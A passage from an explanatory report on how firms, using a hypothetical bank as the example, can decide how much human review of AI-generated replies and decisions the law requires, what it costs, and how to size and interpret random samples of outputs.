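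For a refused pause in loan payments, that might mean a few days. If nobody can undo an output's effects, only review in advance would be enough on either reading. No court has decided the question, and data-protection law may require the bank to review hardship decisions individually whatever the answer.

### The AI Act's timetable and standards

The duties for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The date for standalone systems was previously 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The recitals of the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, refer to delays in preparing technical standards.

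These standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The first, EN 18286, does not help much with sampling. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026.

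The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review could include sampled review, and intervention triggered by alerts is close to selective escalation. The list also has entries on how quickly people must react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

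The draft's only heading on technically preventing unreviewed outputs is in the part on remote biometric identification. If the final version keeps this structure, it will be hard to argue that Article 14 requires a person to validate every output of every high-risk system. Retrospective review alone might still not be enough for a particular system, because another clause in the draft limits the risk that may remain.

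The final standard may closely resemble the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that allows the two European standards bodies to skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation has a positive outcome, and leave the comments for the next version. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are less relevant because they help firms decide whether a system is high-risk, not how many of its outputs to check.

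### How US securities rules treat advertisements and letters

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has long used both approaches in one rulebook. Rule 2210 covers retail communications, meaning written or electronic messages that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days. A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, generally has to approve each one before the firm uses it. Exceptions include messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote a product or service.

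A message to 25 or fewer retail investors is correspondence, which the firm supervises under Rule 3110. The firm must have review procedures that suit its business, size, structure and customers and that can identify complaints and customers' instructions, among other things. It can use risk-based principles to decide how much other correspondence to review.

The supplementary material to Rule 3110 expressly covers firms whose procedures do not require review of all correspondence before it is sent. Such a firm must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor staff to make sure they follow the procedures. It must also record which correspondence was reviewed, who reviewed it and when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Just opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

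FINRA applies the same rules to generative AI, and in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) it reminded firms that its rules are technologically neutral. Under its chatbot guidance, a chatbot's messages may be correspondence or retail communications, depending on the type and number of recipients. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI consider human review of model outputs, including regular checks for errors and bias.

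Suppose the bank has a US brokerage arm that uses the same model. A reply about one customer's account would normally be correspondence, so the brokerage could release it under a risk-based scheme. But if the model sends the same paragraph promoting a fund to 26 retail customers in a month, it is arguably a retail communication and needs approval first. The brokerage could have a supervisor approve each standard passage about its products once, rather than for every customer, and let the model choose between them.

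The distinction between advertisements and letters fits AI imperfectly. If one of 200 employees misunderstands a fee, only that employee's letters are affected, but a single model writing all the letters can repeat the error to thousands of people, as an advertisement would. Sampling is good at finding an error that common, but many customers may have received it by then. FINRA began a broad review of its rules in 2025, so a firm should check the current wording before it builds a system around the 25-person threshold.

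### Supervisors' doubts about human-in-the-loop

Bank regulators have given some support to supervising the whole process, largely because they doubt that checking individual outputs works very well. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports comments by executives of the Bank of England and the FSB in May 2026. The executives wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process in which they use generative AI, as they would have done before using AI.

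These are officials' comments, not rules, and they don't give a bank permission to stop reviewing outputs. An official who thinks a reviewer at the end of the process is a weak control probably wants other controls as well, and would not be satisfied if a bank removed the reviewer and added nothing.

IOSCO expresses a similar doubt in its toolkit for supervisors. According to Mondaq, it notes that human oversight is widely considered effective against AI systems that invent facts, but that overseers may rely too much on the AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It suggests firms consider whether the overseer has the necessary skills and knows the system's design and limits, and whether there is enough accountability for the oversight.

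IOSCO treats human involvement as one of several factors that determine how risky a system is. Supervisors would also consider the system's complexity, the number and type of clients an error could affect, and whether the firm has a way to remedy errors. The bank could remedy wrong fees more easily than wrong deadlines.

In the US, bank supervisors have traditionally approached such questions through model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or that the bank has misused. For many years the main text was 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under it, banks should validate models, monitor them in use, compare their outputs with actual outcomes, and have competent, independent people challenge them, but it does not require anyone to read each output.

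The two agencies had quantitative models in mind, such as those that forecast loan losses. The 2011 text, or whatever a bank's supervisor now applies in its place, may not cover a language model that writes to customers, but the method is still useful by analogy. A bank can eventually compare a loss forecast with its actual losses. It has no such figure for a reply about card fees, so somebody has to read and grade a sample of replies to provide the comparison.

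### More review for less testing in medicines

Draft Annex 22, which would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines, is unusually explicit about when a company needs more human review. Under section 3.3, a company that has tested a model less because a human operator makes the final decision must include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process.

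Section 10.5 covers records of this human review. Depending on how critical the task is and how much the model has been tested, the company may need to review or test every output. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column for the trade publication Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which a company can test the model less if the person becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. He thinks the human side is harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

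The quoted clauses seem to imply, but do not state, that a company that has tested its model thoroughly can review fewer outputs, at least for less critical tasks. They give no figure for how much testing would justify a given reduction in review.

The draft would also require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would have to measure how well people do the job now. The bank would benefit from doing the same, because if 1% of the model's replies contain a material error, it can't tell whether that is an improvement without knowing how often its staff made such errors.

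A firm outside the medicines industry should be careful about applying this approach to a language model. The draft covers models that do not change in use and always give the same output for the same input. It advises against using generative AI for critical manufacturing tasks (those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity). For less critical tasks, it calls for qualified people to be responsible for checking that generative AI's outputs suit their purpose.

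The annex was also still a draft when Bhandari's column appeared on 4 November 2026. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency said it expected a final document by the end of the year.

Bhandari also describes an error that review of every output failed to catch. A client used an AI tool to classify the risk of incidents in its factories, and its quality team approved each classification. When the client compared several months of results by site, it found that every incident at one site had been rated medium or low. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When the model did not find words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, even to some incidents that should have been rated high.

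Each classification had seemed plausible to the person approving it. This is one consultant's account of one client, but the same problem could easily arise elsewhere. A reviewer at the bank may find nothing wrong with a single reply to a customer abroad, while a comparison by country would show that the model's replies never mention one country's longer deadline for disputing a payment. Even a firm that reviews every output should also look at the results in groups.

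### What the ICO expects a firm to document

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit for AI, sets out how firms can meet the ICO's expectations when people test an AI system. A firm should write a test plan that states its criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rate and accepted tolerance, as well as the checks that will show whether the error rate is within that tolerance.

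For the bank's replies, the core of such a plan could fit on half a page:

| Entry | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Sampling method | Each day, software selects replies at random from all those sent, flagged or not |
| Sample size | 1,000 replies a month |
| Target | No more than 1% of replies contain a material error |
| Tolerance | The bank acts if the upper bound on the error rate exceeds 2% |
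| Action | A person reads every reply on the affected topic before it goes out, until the fault is fixed |

The figures are illustrative, and a bank would need to calculate the sample size. But the distinction between target and tolerance is important, because a bank that records only a target has to decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it, when there is pressure to keep the system running.

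The ICO also wants firms to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, report test results to senior management, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. Reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions. If a third party reviews the outputs, the firm should check that it does so at the right stages. The ICO's suggested options include a fallback for when reviewers find a serious fault and a switch to manual review if performance falls below the acceptable level.

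The ICO wants the sample to test the system's accuracy and bias, not to replace meaningful human involvement. The bank could therefore need both the sample and human involvement for its hardship decisions.

### Conditions that recur

These texts come from different fields, and several are drafts or guidance, but many of the same conditions recur. The middle column below gives what a law or regulator has stated. The right-hand column is an inference about what a firm would need in order to review only a sample of outputs, and no regulator has endorsed it as a complete test.

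| Condition | What the texts state | What it suggests for a sampling scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight fits the risk | The AI Act requires measures commensurate with the risks; FINRA allows risk-based review of much correspondence | Sort outputs by the harm an error could do, and sample only where the firm can tolerate some errors |
| Evidence that the system works | Draft Annex 22 links review to testing; the ICO wants a target accuracy and a tolerance | Measure the error rate before cutting review, and keep measuring it afterwards |
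| Capable reviewers | The AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support; IOSCO suggests checking skills and knowledge | Test whether reviewers find errors, and limit how much each one has to read |
| Power to intervene | Under the AI Act, overseers must be able to override outputs and stop the system | Make sure a person can still reach and correct an output nobody sampled |
| Records | FINRA requires evidence of review; the ICO wants a log of overrides | Record how each output came to be reviewed and what the reviewer did |
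| Someone answers for the whole | Bank of England and FSB executives want responsibility for the entire process | Name the manager who approved the sampling rate and can raise it |

The inference about intervention is the least certain because it depends on a reading of Article 14 that the Spanish agency might not accept, particularly for decisions about money that people urgently need. The inference about measuring the error rate is safer, because a firm that doesn't know the rate could hardly show that its review was proportionate to the risk.

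A simple scheme can meet these conditions. For its general replies, the bank could review a random sample, flag riskier topics, maintain a working complaints route, and send the results each month to a manager who can switch the system off. If the system started quoting the wrong fees, the bank would have a realistic chance of finding out and could refund the customers. The same scheme would be harder to defend for hardship refusals, where a correction may come too late.

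### No official sampling rate

None of these texts specifies an acceptable sampling rate for AI outputs. For ordinary messages, FINRA accepted in Regulatory Notice 07-59, its 2007 guidance on reviewing electronic communications, that firms may review a percentage, and explained that no regulation sets a minimum. The amount has to be reasonable given factors such as the firm's size, business and customers.

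There also appears to be no published case of a regulator penalising a firm for sampling too few AI outputs. Regulators do punish other failures of review. In 2013, FINRA fined the brokerage LPL Financial $7.5 million over email failures that, among other things, prevented it from reviewing tens of millions of messages. But that case concerned systems that did not work, and it doesn't show what percentage of messages would have been enough to review.

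Without an official review rate, firms have some freedom to choose their own, but they cannot defend it by citing a norm. If the bank reads 1,000 of its 100,000 replies, it would do better to show what error rate a sample of 1,000 can detect, and why errors at that rate would be tolerable for the customers who receive them. Arguing that 1% is common in the industry would not help its case.

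## Deciding how much review is worth paying for

Where the law lets a firm choose how many outputs to review, the choice is partly about money. A bank that spends $4 checking each reply about card fees will want to know whether such checks prevent at least $4 of harm each, on average.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an output has a probability *p* of containing a material error, and an error that takes effect costs *L*. If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If someone reviews it at a cost of *k* and has a catch rate of *c*, the bank pays *k* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* from the errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper choice when

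*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Review is worth paying for when the chance of a material error, times the catch rate, times the loss avoided (*L*), exceeds the cost of the review. *L* includes only what review avoids, so if the bank still spends $2 rewriting a reply after catching an error, that $2 is subtracted from *L*.

Review pays for itself when the loss from an error exceeds the break-even loss, *k* / (*p* × *c*), or equivalently when the probability of an error exceeds the break-even probability, *k* / (*c* × *L*). With the bank's $4 reviews and 80% catch rate, a reply in which an error would cost $100 is worth reviewing if it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If an error would cost $1,000, the threshold is 0.5%. If an error would cost less than $5, review costs more than it saves even when the reply is certain to be wrong.

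*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for data that software extracts from financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for every field, because fields differ in the cost of an error, the cost of review and the effectiveness of reviewers. The same applies to the bank's topics, since a wrong dispute deadline usually costs a customer more than wrong branch hours.

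### What the bank gets for its money

The table applies the rule to the bank's 100,000 general replies, on the assumption that reviewers read each reply before it goes out.

| Replies reviewed | Hours a month | Cost | Errors caught | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 8,333 | $400,000 | 800 of 1,000 | $500 |
| A random 5,000 | 417 | $20,000 | 40 | $500 |
| The 5,000 flagged | 417 | $20,000 | 480 | about $42 |
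| The 95,000 unflagged | 7,917 | $380,000 | 320 | about $1,190 |

Reviewing everything and reviewing a random 5% have the same break-even loss because the error rate is 1% in both cases. The break-even loss is much lower for flagged replies because 12% of them contain a material error, compared with about 0.4% of unflagged replies.

A bank that already has a flag should compare the cost of each extra group of reviews with the losses that group avoids. The $500 figure for full review can mislead it, because that figure averages over all the replies. Suppose an escaped error costs $600. Reviewing every reply costs $400,000 and avoids $480,000 of losses, which leaves the bank $80,000 ahead. Reviewing only the flagged replies costs $20,000 and avoids $288,000, which leaves it $268,000 ahead. Going on to review the other 95,000 replies would cost $380,000 and avoid only $192,000.

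A reviewer also doesn't have to check the whole reply. If checking only the amounts and dates took one minute, cost 80 cents and caught half of the material errors, the break-even loss for unflagged replies would fall from about $1,190 to $380.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model decided how much of a draft to check. Under the prompt's assumptions, a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. The model almost always checked either every line or none, and it switched near the break-even rate, although partial checks would have had some value. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but a bank that offers its reviewers only "read it" or "skip it" limits them to the same all-or-nothing choice.

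### Delay and queues

The $4 covers the reviewer's time but not the customer's wait. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits the cost of escalating a task into a fixed review cost and a congestion cost that grows with the queue. Every flagged reply incurs the congestion cost, including the 88% that were fine. If waiting costs $1 per reply, the break-even loss for flagged replies rises from about $42 to $52.

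Waits can grow very quickly when reviewers are almost fully busy. Suppose the bank employs three reviewers for 160 hours a month each, giving it 480 hours for 417 hours of work. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, models escalations as a standard queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. Under that model, a flagged reply would wait about 10 minutes on average.

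If the number of flagged replies rose by 10%, the average wait would more than triple, to about 34 minutes. Adding a fourth reviewer at that volume would cut the wait to about 2 minutes. At 5,760 flagged replies a month, the current reviewers would be fully occupied and the queue would keep growing. These figures assume that replies arrive only during working hours and that reviewers do nothing else, so real waits would probably be longer.

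*SARC* concludes that a firm can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. It also treats review as ineffective if the wait for review is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. In that case the firm has to hire more reviewers, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action or refuse it by default. Refusing by default is a poor choice for hardship relief, because the refusal itself does the harm.

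Another option is to accept more errors when reviewers are short of time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that tolerates more misclassification at those times to keep the number of escalated cases within reviewers' capacity. The size of the review team then determines how many errors get through, so a bank that does this should at least record the higher tolerance as a decision about risk.

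The same thing can happen without anyone deciding on it. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, each minute spent checking one draft delays all the work behind it, so checking causes more total delay when the queue is longer. Reviewers who respond sensibly to that delay raise their threshold for checking a draft, and more drafts go out unchecked.

### Good replies that reviewers reject

Reviewers sometimes reject correct replies. If they reject 2% of the correct replies they read, and each unnecessary rewrite costs $10, reviewing the flagged replies costs another $880 a month. This raises the break-even loss only from about $42 to $44.

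Rewriting a correct reply does much more harm if it introduces an error. Among the 95,000 unflagged replies, reviewers would catch 320 errors, but they would also read 94,600 correct replies. If they introduced errors into one in 300 of those, they would create about as many errors as they removed, and the bank would have spent $380,000 with no net improvement. Among the flagged replies, they would have to introduce errors into about one in nine correct replies to cancel the benefit. Reviewers therefore need to be very careful when the outputs they review are nearly always right.

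### The fixed cost of a flag

The bank also has to pay someone to build, test and maintain the flag. If this costs $10,000 a month, the break-even loss for flagged replies rises to about $63, still far below the $500 for random or full review.

At a smaller firm the fixed cost matters more. With 1,000 replies a month and the same error rates, the flag would mark 50 replies, and reviewers would catch about five errors at a total cost of $10,200, or more than $2,000 per error. A firm of that size should probably read all 1,000 replies instead, which would cost $4,000 and catch eight errors.

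The estimate of what a flag will find can also be too optimistic. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that the commercially relevant figure is the share of output a person must still inspect, and compares two ways of calculating it. Choosing the threshold after seeing where the errors were gives a minimum that no real deployment can achieve. Setting the threshold on half of the cases and applying it to the other half gives a realistic figure, which the bank should use in the break-even rule.

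### Rare large losses and repeated errors

An average loss is hard to estimate when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 material errors cost $50 and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,050, which would justify full review if the bank had no flag. But if the bank estimates the average from 100 complaints, there is about a 90% chance that none involves the $1 million error, in which case its estimate will be $50.

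Collecting a few more complaints won't solve this, so a bank does better to identify in advance the topics that could lead to a very large loss, such as instructions for transferring the proceeds of a house sale, and send those replies to a person regardless of the average. The break-even rule also treats one loss of $1 million as equal to 20,000 losses of $50. That may be reasonable for a large bank, but not for a customer who loses the whole $1 million.

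The rule undervalues review when the same error appears in many replies. Suppose 300 of the month's errors come from one outdated fee. A random sample of 5,000 replies would contain about 15 of them, and reviewers would catch about 12. At $100 per error, catching 40 errors across the whole sample saves only $4,000, while the review costs $20,000. But if a reviewer's report leads someone to correct the fee, the bank avoids a further $30,000 in losses for every month the fee would otherwise have stayed wrong. Discoveries like this, together with the estimate of the error rate, usually have to justify the cost of random review.

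Preventing errors may also be cheaper than catching them. Halving the model's error rate would avoid 500 errors a month, slightly more than the 480 that reviewers catch among the flagged replies.

### Measured evidence from software companies

The best data on review capacity come from programming, where a developer usually submits a change as a "pull request" and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

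The company got close to its target after ten months. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI tools with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written human comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half.

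The slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025, and that figure then fell. But for pull requests with a substantive human review, the figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before AI use took off. He and colleagues conclude that the company reduced its delays by bypassing human reviewers, who had not become any faster.

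He and colleagues didn't find a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were not disproportionately likely to fix bugs after merging AI-written code. This may mean that much of the lost review was not worth its cost, but these measures miss many defects and incidents, and maintenance problems could take longer to appear.

The study covers one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on spending for AI tools. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the estimate for output does not come from a randomised experiment. The figures on review are weaker evidence of cause, because they describe a trend without a comparison group. The measure of substantive review is also imperfect, because it counts a careful review that produces no comments as a silent approval.

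Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those asked how keeping up with reviews had changed since AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said easier. In a separate question, 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time.

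Most respondents thought that AI had made their own reviewing better and faster, but those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because people with heavy workloads are more likely to turn to AI. Only 9% of the developers invited gave usable responses, and those who felt overwhelmed may have been keener to answer or too busy to do so.

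A larger dataset, covering more than 10,000 developers, shows a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites these 2025 figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. The average pull request was also 154% larger, so reviewers may have spent some of the extra time reading more code.

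Based on these studies, reviewers will probably become a bottleneck when AI multiplies output and the review team grows more slowly. The studies don't show how large the effect would be at a bank. Code reviewers usually write code as well, whereas a bank could hire people who only review replies. A code change can also break something elsewhere in the product, while most replies are short and independent of each other.

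### Few figures outside software

There is much less evidence on what it costs to review letters, decisions or other business documents. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates that a manager would need 3 hours and 10 minutes to read the new guidance, at a cost of £111 per organisation, but it doesn't estimate the time or cost of reviewing a decision.

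The ICO's figure of £35 an hour, which includes an allowance for non-wage costs, can still serve as a rough check. At that rate, a five-minute review of a reply costs about £3 and a 15-minute review of a hardship decision almost £9. The ICO also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These percentages don't show how long checking takes or how many errors it finds.

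Some published estimates of how much oversight slows work are calculated from assumptions. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes three levels of oversight for AI-written code at banks and estimates that coding under the scheme would be 84% to 97% as fast as coding without such controls. The estimate depends on assumed values for the share of work at each level and how much each level slows it down. Kang states that no data from real use were available.

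A firm will usually get better numbers from its own trial. The bank could check the $4 figure better by timing a few hundred reviews, including the minutes spent looking up facts and rewriting, than by relying on any of these sources. It also needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate, because if they catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%, every break-even loss in the table doubles.

### Losses that fall on customers

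The break-even rule doesn't specify whose losses to count in *L*. A finance department will naturally count refunds, complaint handling and perhaps lost business, because those appear in the bank's accounts, but a customer's missed deadline or lost afternoon on the phone doesn't appear there.

Leaving out those losses can reverse the decision. Suppose an average error costs the bank $30 and the customer another $120 that nobody refunds, and reviewing the flagged replies costs $20,000. If the bank counts only its own $30, the reviews avoid $14,400 of losses and the bank should stop. If it counts the full $150, they avoid $72,000 and are clearly worthwhile.

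The ICO's impact assessment recognises this problem for automated decisions. It says that when these decisions go wrong, individuals often suffer the consequences, such as delays, stress or unfair outcomes, while the organisations that use the systems do not. It calls this a market failure and one of the reasons for regulating.

Complaints, fines and damage to its reputation make a bank pay for some of its customers' losses, but only when customers notice the error and know whom to blame. Someone who believes a wrong reply about a dispute deadline may simply give up the claim. The bank therefore can't use a calculation based on its own losses to show that a profitable level of review is acceptable for customers.

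Stress and unfairness are hard to price, and any figure will be open to dispute. The bank can instead work backwards from the break-even loss. If it leaves the 95,000 unflagged replies unread to save money, it is assuming that the average error among them costs everyone affected less than about $1,190 in total. That is probably reasonable for general questions about cards and fees, but a manager should still write the assumption down so that someone who knows more about customers' losses can challenge it.

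### Cost and per-output duties

Cost is a sound reason to do less review of many of the bank's general replies. Reading every unflagged reply would take nearly 8,000 hours a month to catch 320 errors, and the bank could probably help customers more by spending some of that money on better source data or faster complaint handling. Process duties leave some room to adjust the amount of review, but mainly according to risk. The AI Act, for example, does not list the cost of review among the factors oversight must be commensurate with.

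For a per-output duty, the break-even calculation doesn't matter. Suppose it costs $12 to review a hardship decision, 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Review is then worth its cost only if the average error costs more than $750. If the bank believed an average error cost only $500, it would have no financial reason to review. Where the law requires a person to take part in each decision, the bank would still have to review all 2,000 decisions each month, at a cost of $24,000.

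Adding the expected fine to *L*, as some managers will try to do, does little to fix the calculation. If the chance of being caught is small, the expected fine will be small for almost any breach. This approach also treats the duty as something the bank may ignore if it is willing to pay the fine. A customer who is entitled to a human decision is entitled to it even if ignoring the law would be profitable.

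Kang rightly proposes checking first whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function. If so, the work goes to the strictest level, even if a mistake would be easy to reverse. Kang's main example is a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for functions such as approving credit or opening accounts. The word "oversight" may give Thai banks some choice about how to involve people, but they cannot leave people out to save money.

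Cost can still help a firm choose between lawful arrangements. In the UK, the bank could compare the $24,000 for reviewing every hardship decision with the cost of providing the safeguards for automated ones, and with the cost of the mixed arrangement, in which people decide only the applications the system would refuse. If all three cost too much, the bank can stop using the system for hardship decisions.

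## Drawing the sample and deciding what its result means

The break-even rule needs an error rate, which a real bank has to estimate from a random sample of its replies. The sample size depends on how low an upper bound the bank wants on that rate.

### How many outputs to read

Suppose a share *p* of outputs contains a material error and, for the moment, that reviewers miss nothing. A randomly chosen output is free of material errors with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all error-free with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After an error-free sample, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

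(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Upper bound the bank wants | Error-free reviews needed | Cost at $4 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $1,196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $11,980 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $119,824 |

Under the "rule of three", a common shortcut, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* error-free reviews is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials to estimate how common a side effect could be when no participant had it.

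The formula doesn't include the bank's total output, which matters only when reviewers read a large share of it. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 258 error-free reviews for a batch of 1,000 outputs and 298 for a batch of 100,000.

Sampling the same percentage can therefore give very different upper bounds on the error rate. If the bank reads 5% of its 2,000 hardship decisions and finds no errors, the upper bound is about 3%, so nearly 60 decisions could still be wrong. If it reads 5% of its 100,000 general replies and finds none, the upper bound is about 0.06%.

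Software should draw the sample from a complete list of outputs, and reviewers should not be able to swap a long or awkward output for an easier one. If they can't judge an output because a record is missing, the cautious choice is to count that output as an error.

### When reviewers find errors

If reviewers find a few errors in a large sample, the bank can calculate the upper bound by dividing one of these numbers by the number of reviews. The numbers come from the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events.

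| Errors found | Number to divide by the reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.30 |
| 4 | 9.15 |
| 10 | 16.96 |

Suppose the bank's reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged replies and report 4 errors. The best estimate of the rate at which they report errors is 0.4%, and the upper bound is 9.15/1,000, or about 0.92%. (An exact binomial calculation gives 0.91%.)

However, these reviewers catch only 80% of material errors. Dividing by 0.8 raises the upper bound to about 1.14%, or nearly 1,100 errors among the 95,000 unflagged replies. The true number in this example is 400. The 1,100 is the highest plausible number given the sample, so a manager should not report it as the expected number.

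The 80% catch rate is also an estimate. If it came from a test in which reviewers found 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66%. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures at 95% overall confidence raises the upper bound to about 1.5%.

Reviewers also raise false alarms by marking correct replies as wrong. The usual correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is one of the methods that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) considers for AI judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of other models. It works for human reviewers too:

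true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the bank's reviewers wrongly mark one correct reply in 1,000 as an error, the estimated error rate among unflagged replies is (0.4% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.38%. Without false alarms, it would be 0.5%. If they wrongly mark four in 1,000, false alarms could explain all four reports, and the estimate falls to zero.

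A false-alarm rate based on a few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue with only three labels of the relevant kind, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, but if a bank did this, the zero would not be evidence that it had no errors.

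If the bank only wants an upper bound, it can ignore false alarms, because doing so can make the bound too high but not too low. It can also have a second person recheck the four reported errors, which takes about 20 minutes. This removes many false alarms, but the second person may also dismiss a real error, so the bank should measure the catch rate of the two steps together.

### Rare catastrophic errors

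Suppose one reply in 100,000 gives a customer the wrong account details for transferring the proceeds of a house sale. The bank sends about one such reply a month, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. An error-free sample would still be compatible with about 300 such replies a month.

To bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000, the bank would need to review 299,572 replies and find no errors. That is three months of replies and would cost about $1.2 million, and there could still be one disaster a month.

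Automated tests can be much larger, but they have the same limitation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran language models on maths problems generated from templates, with a million runs per evaluation. Where a model never failed, the reported upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053%. At the bank's volume, this would still allow about one failure every two months. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that low-probability events can become "eventual certainties" at large scale.

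*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare. The method makes the failures more common, measures them, and extrapolates back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled runs for failures as rare as one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

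That could help a model developer, but the method uses the changes that safety training made to the model's word probabilities, and a bank that rents its model may not have access to these. The method also extrapolates, so it can't rule out a failure that behaves differently in the altered model.

A clean test record is even weaker evidence of safety when an AI agent can retry a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, in which an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

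The bank can't rely on sampling for replies about house-sale transfers. It could send every such reply to a person for review. It could also stop the model from writing account details and insert them from a verified record.

### High-harm topics and small groups

A random sample of all unflagged replies may contain very few on the topics where errors matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the 95,000 replies concern deadlines for disputing a payment. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 21 of them, and even if all 21 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that topic would still be 13%.

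The bank can instead draw a stratified sample by dividing the replies into groups and sampling each one separately. It needs to review 277 of the 2,000 deadline replies and find no errors to bring the upper bound on their error rate to 1%. That is almost as many as the 298 it needs for all 95,000 unflagged replies together. The same applies to small groups of customers, such as those who write in a second language. The rule of three also works for subgroups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives age and gender groups as examples.

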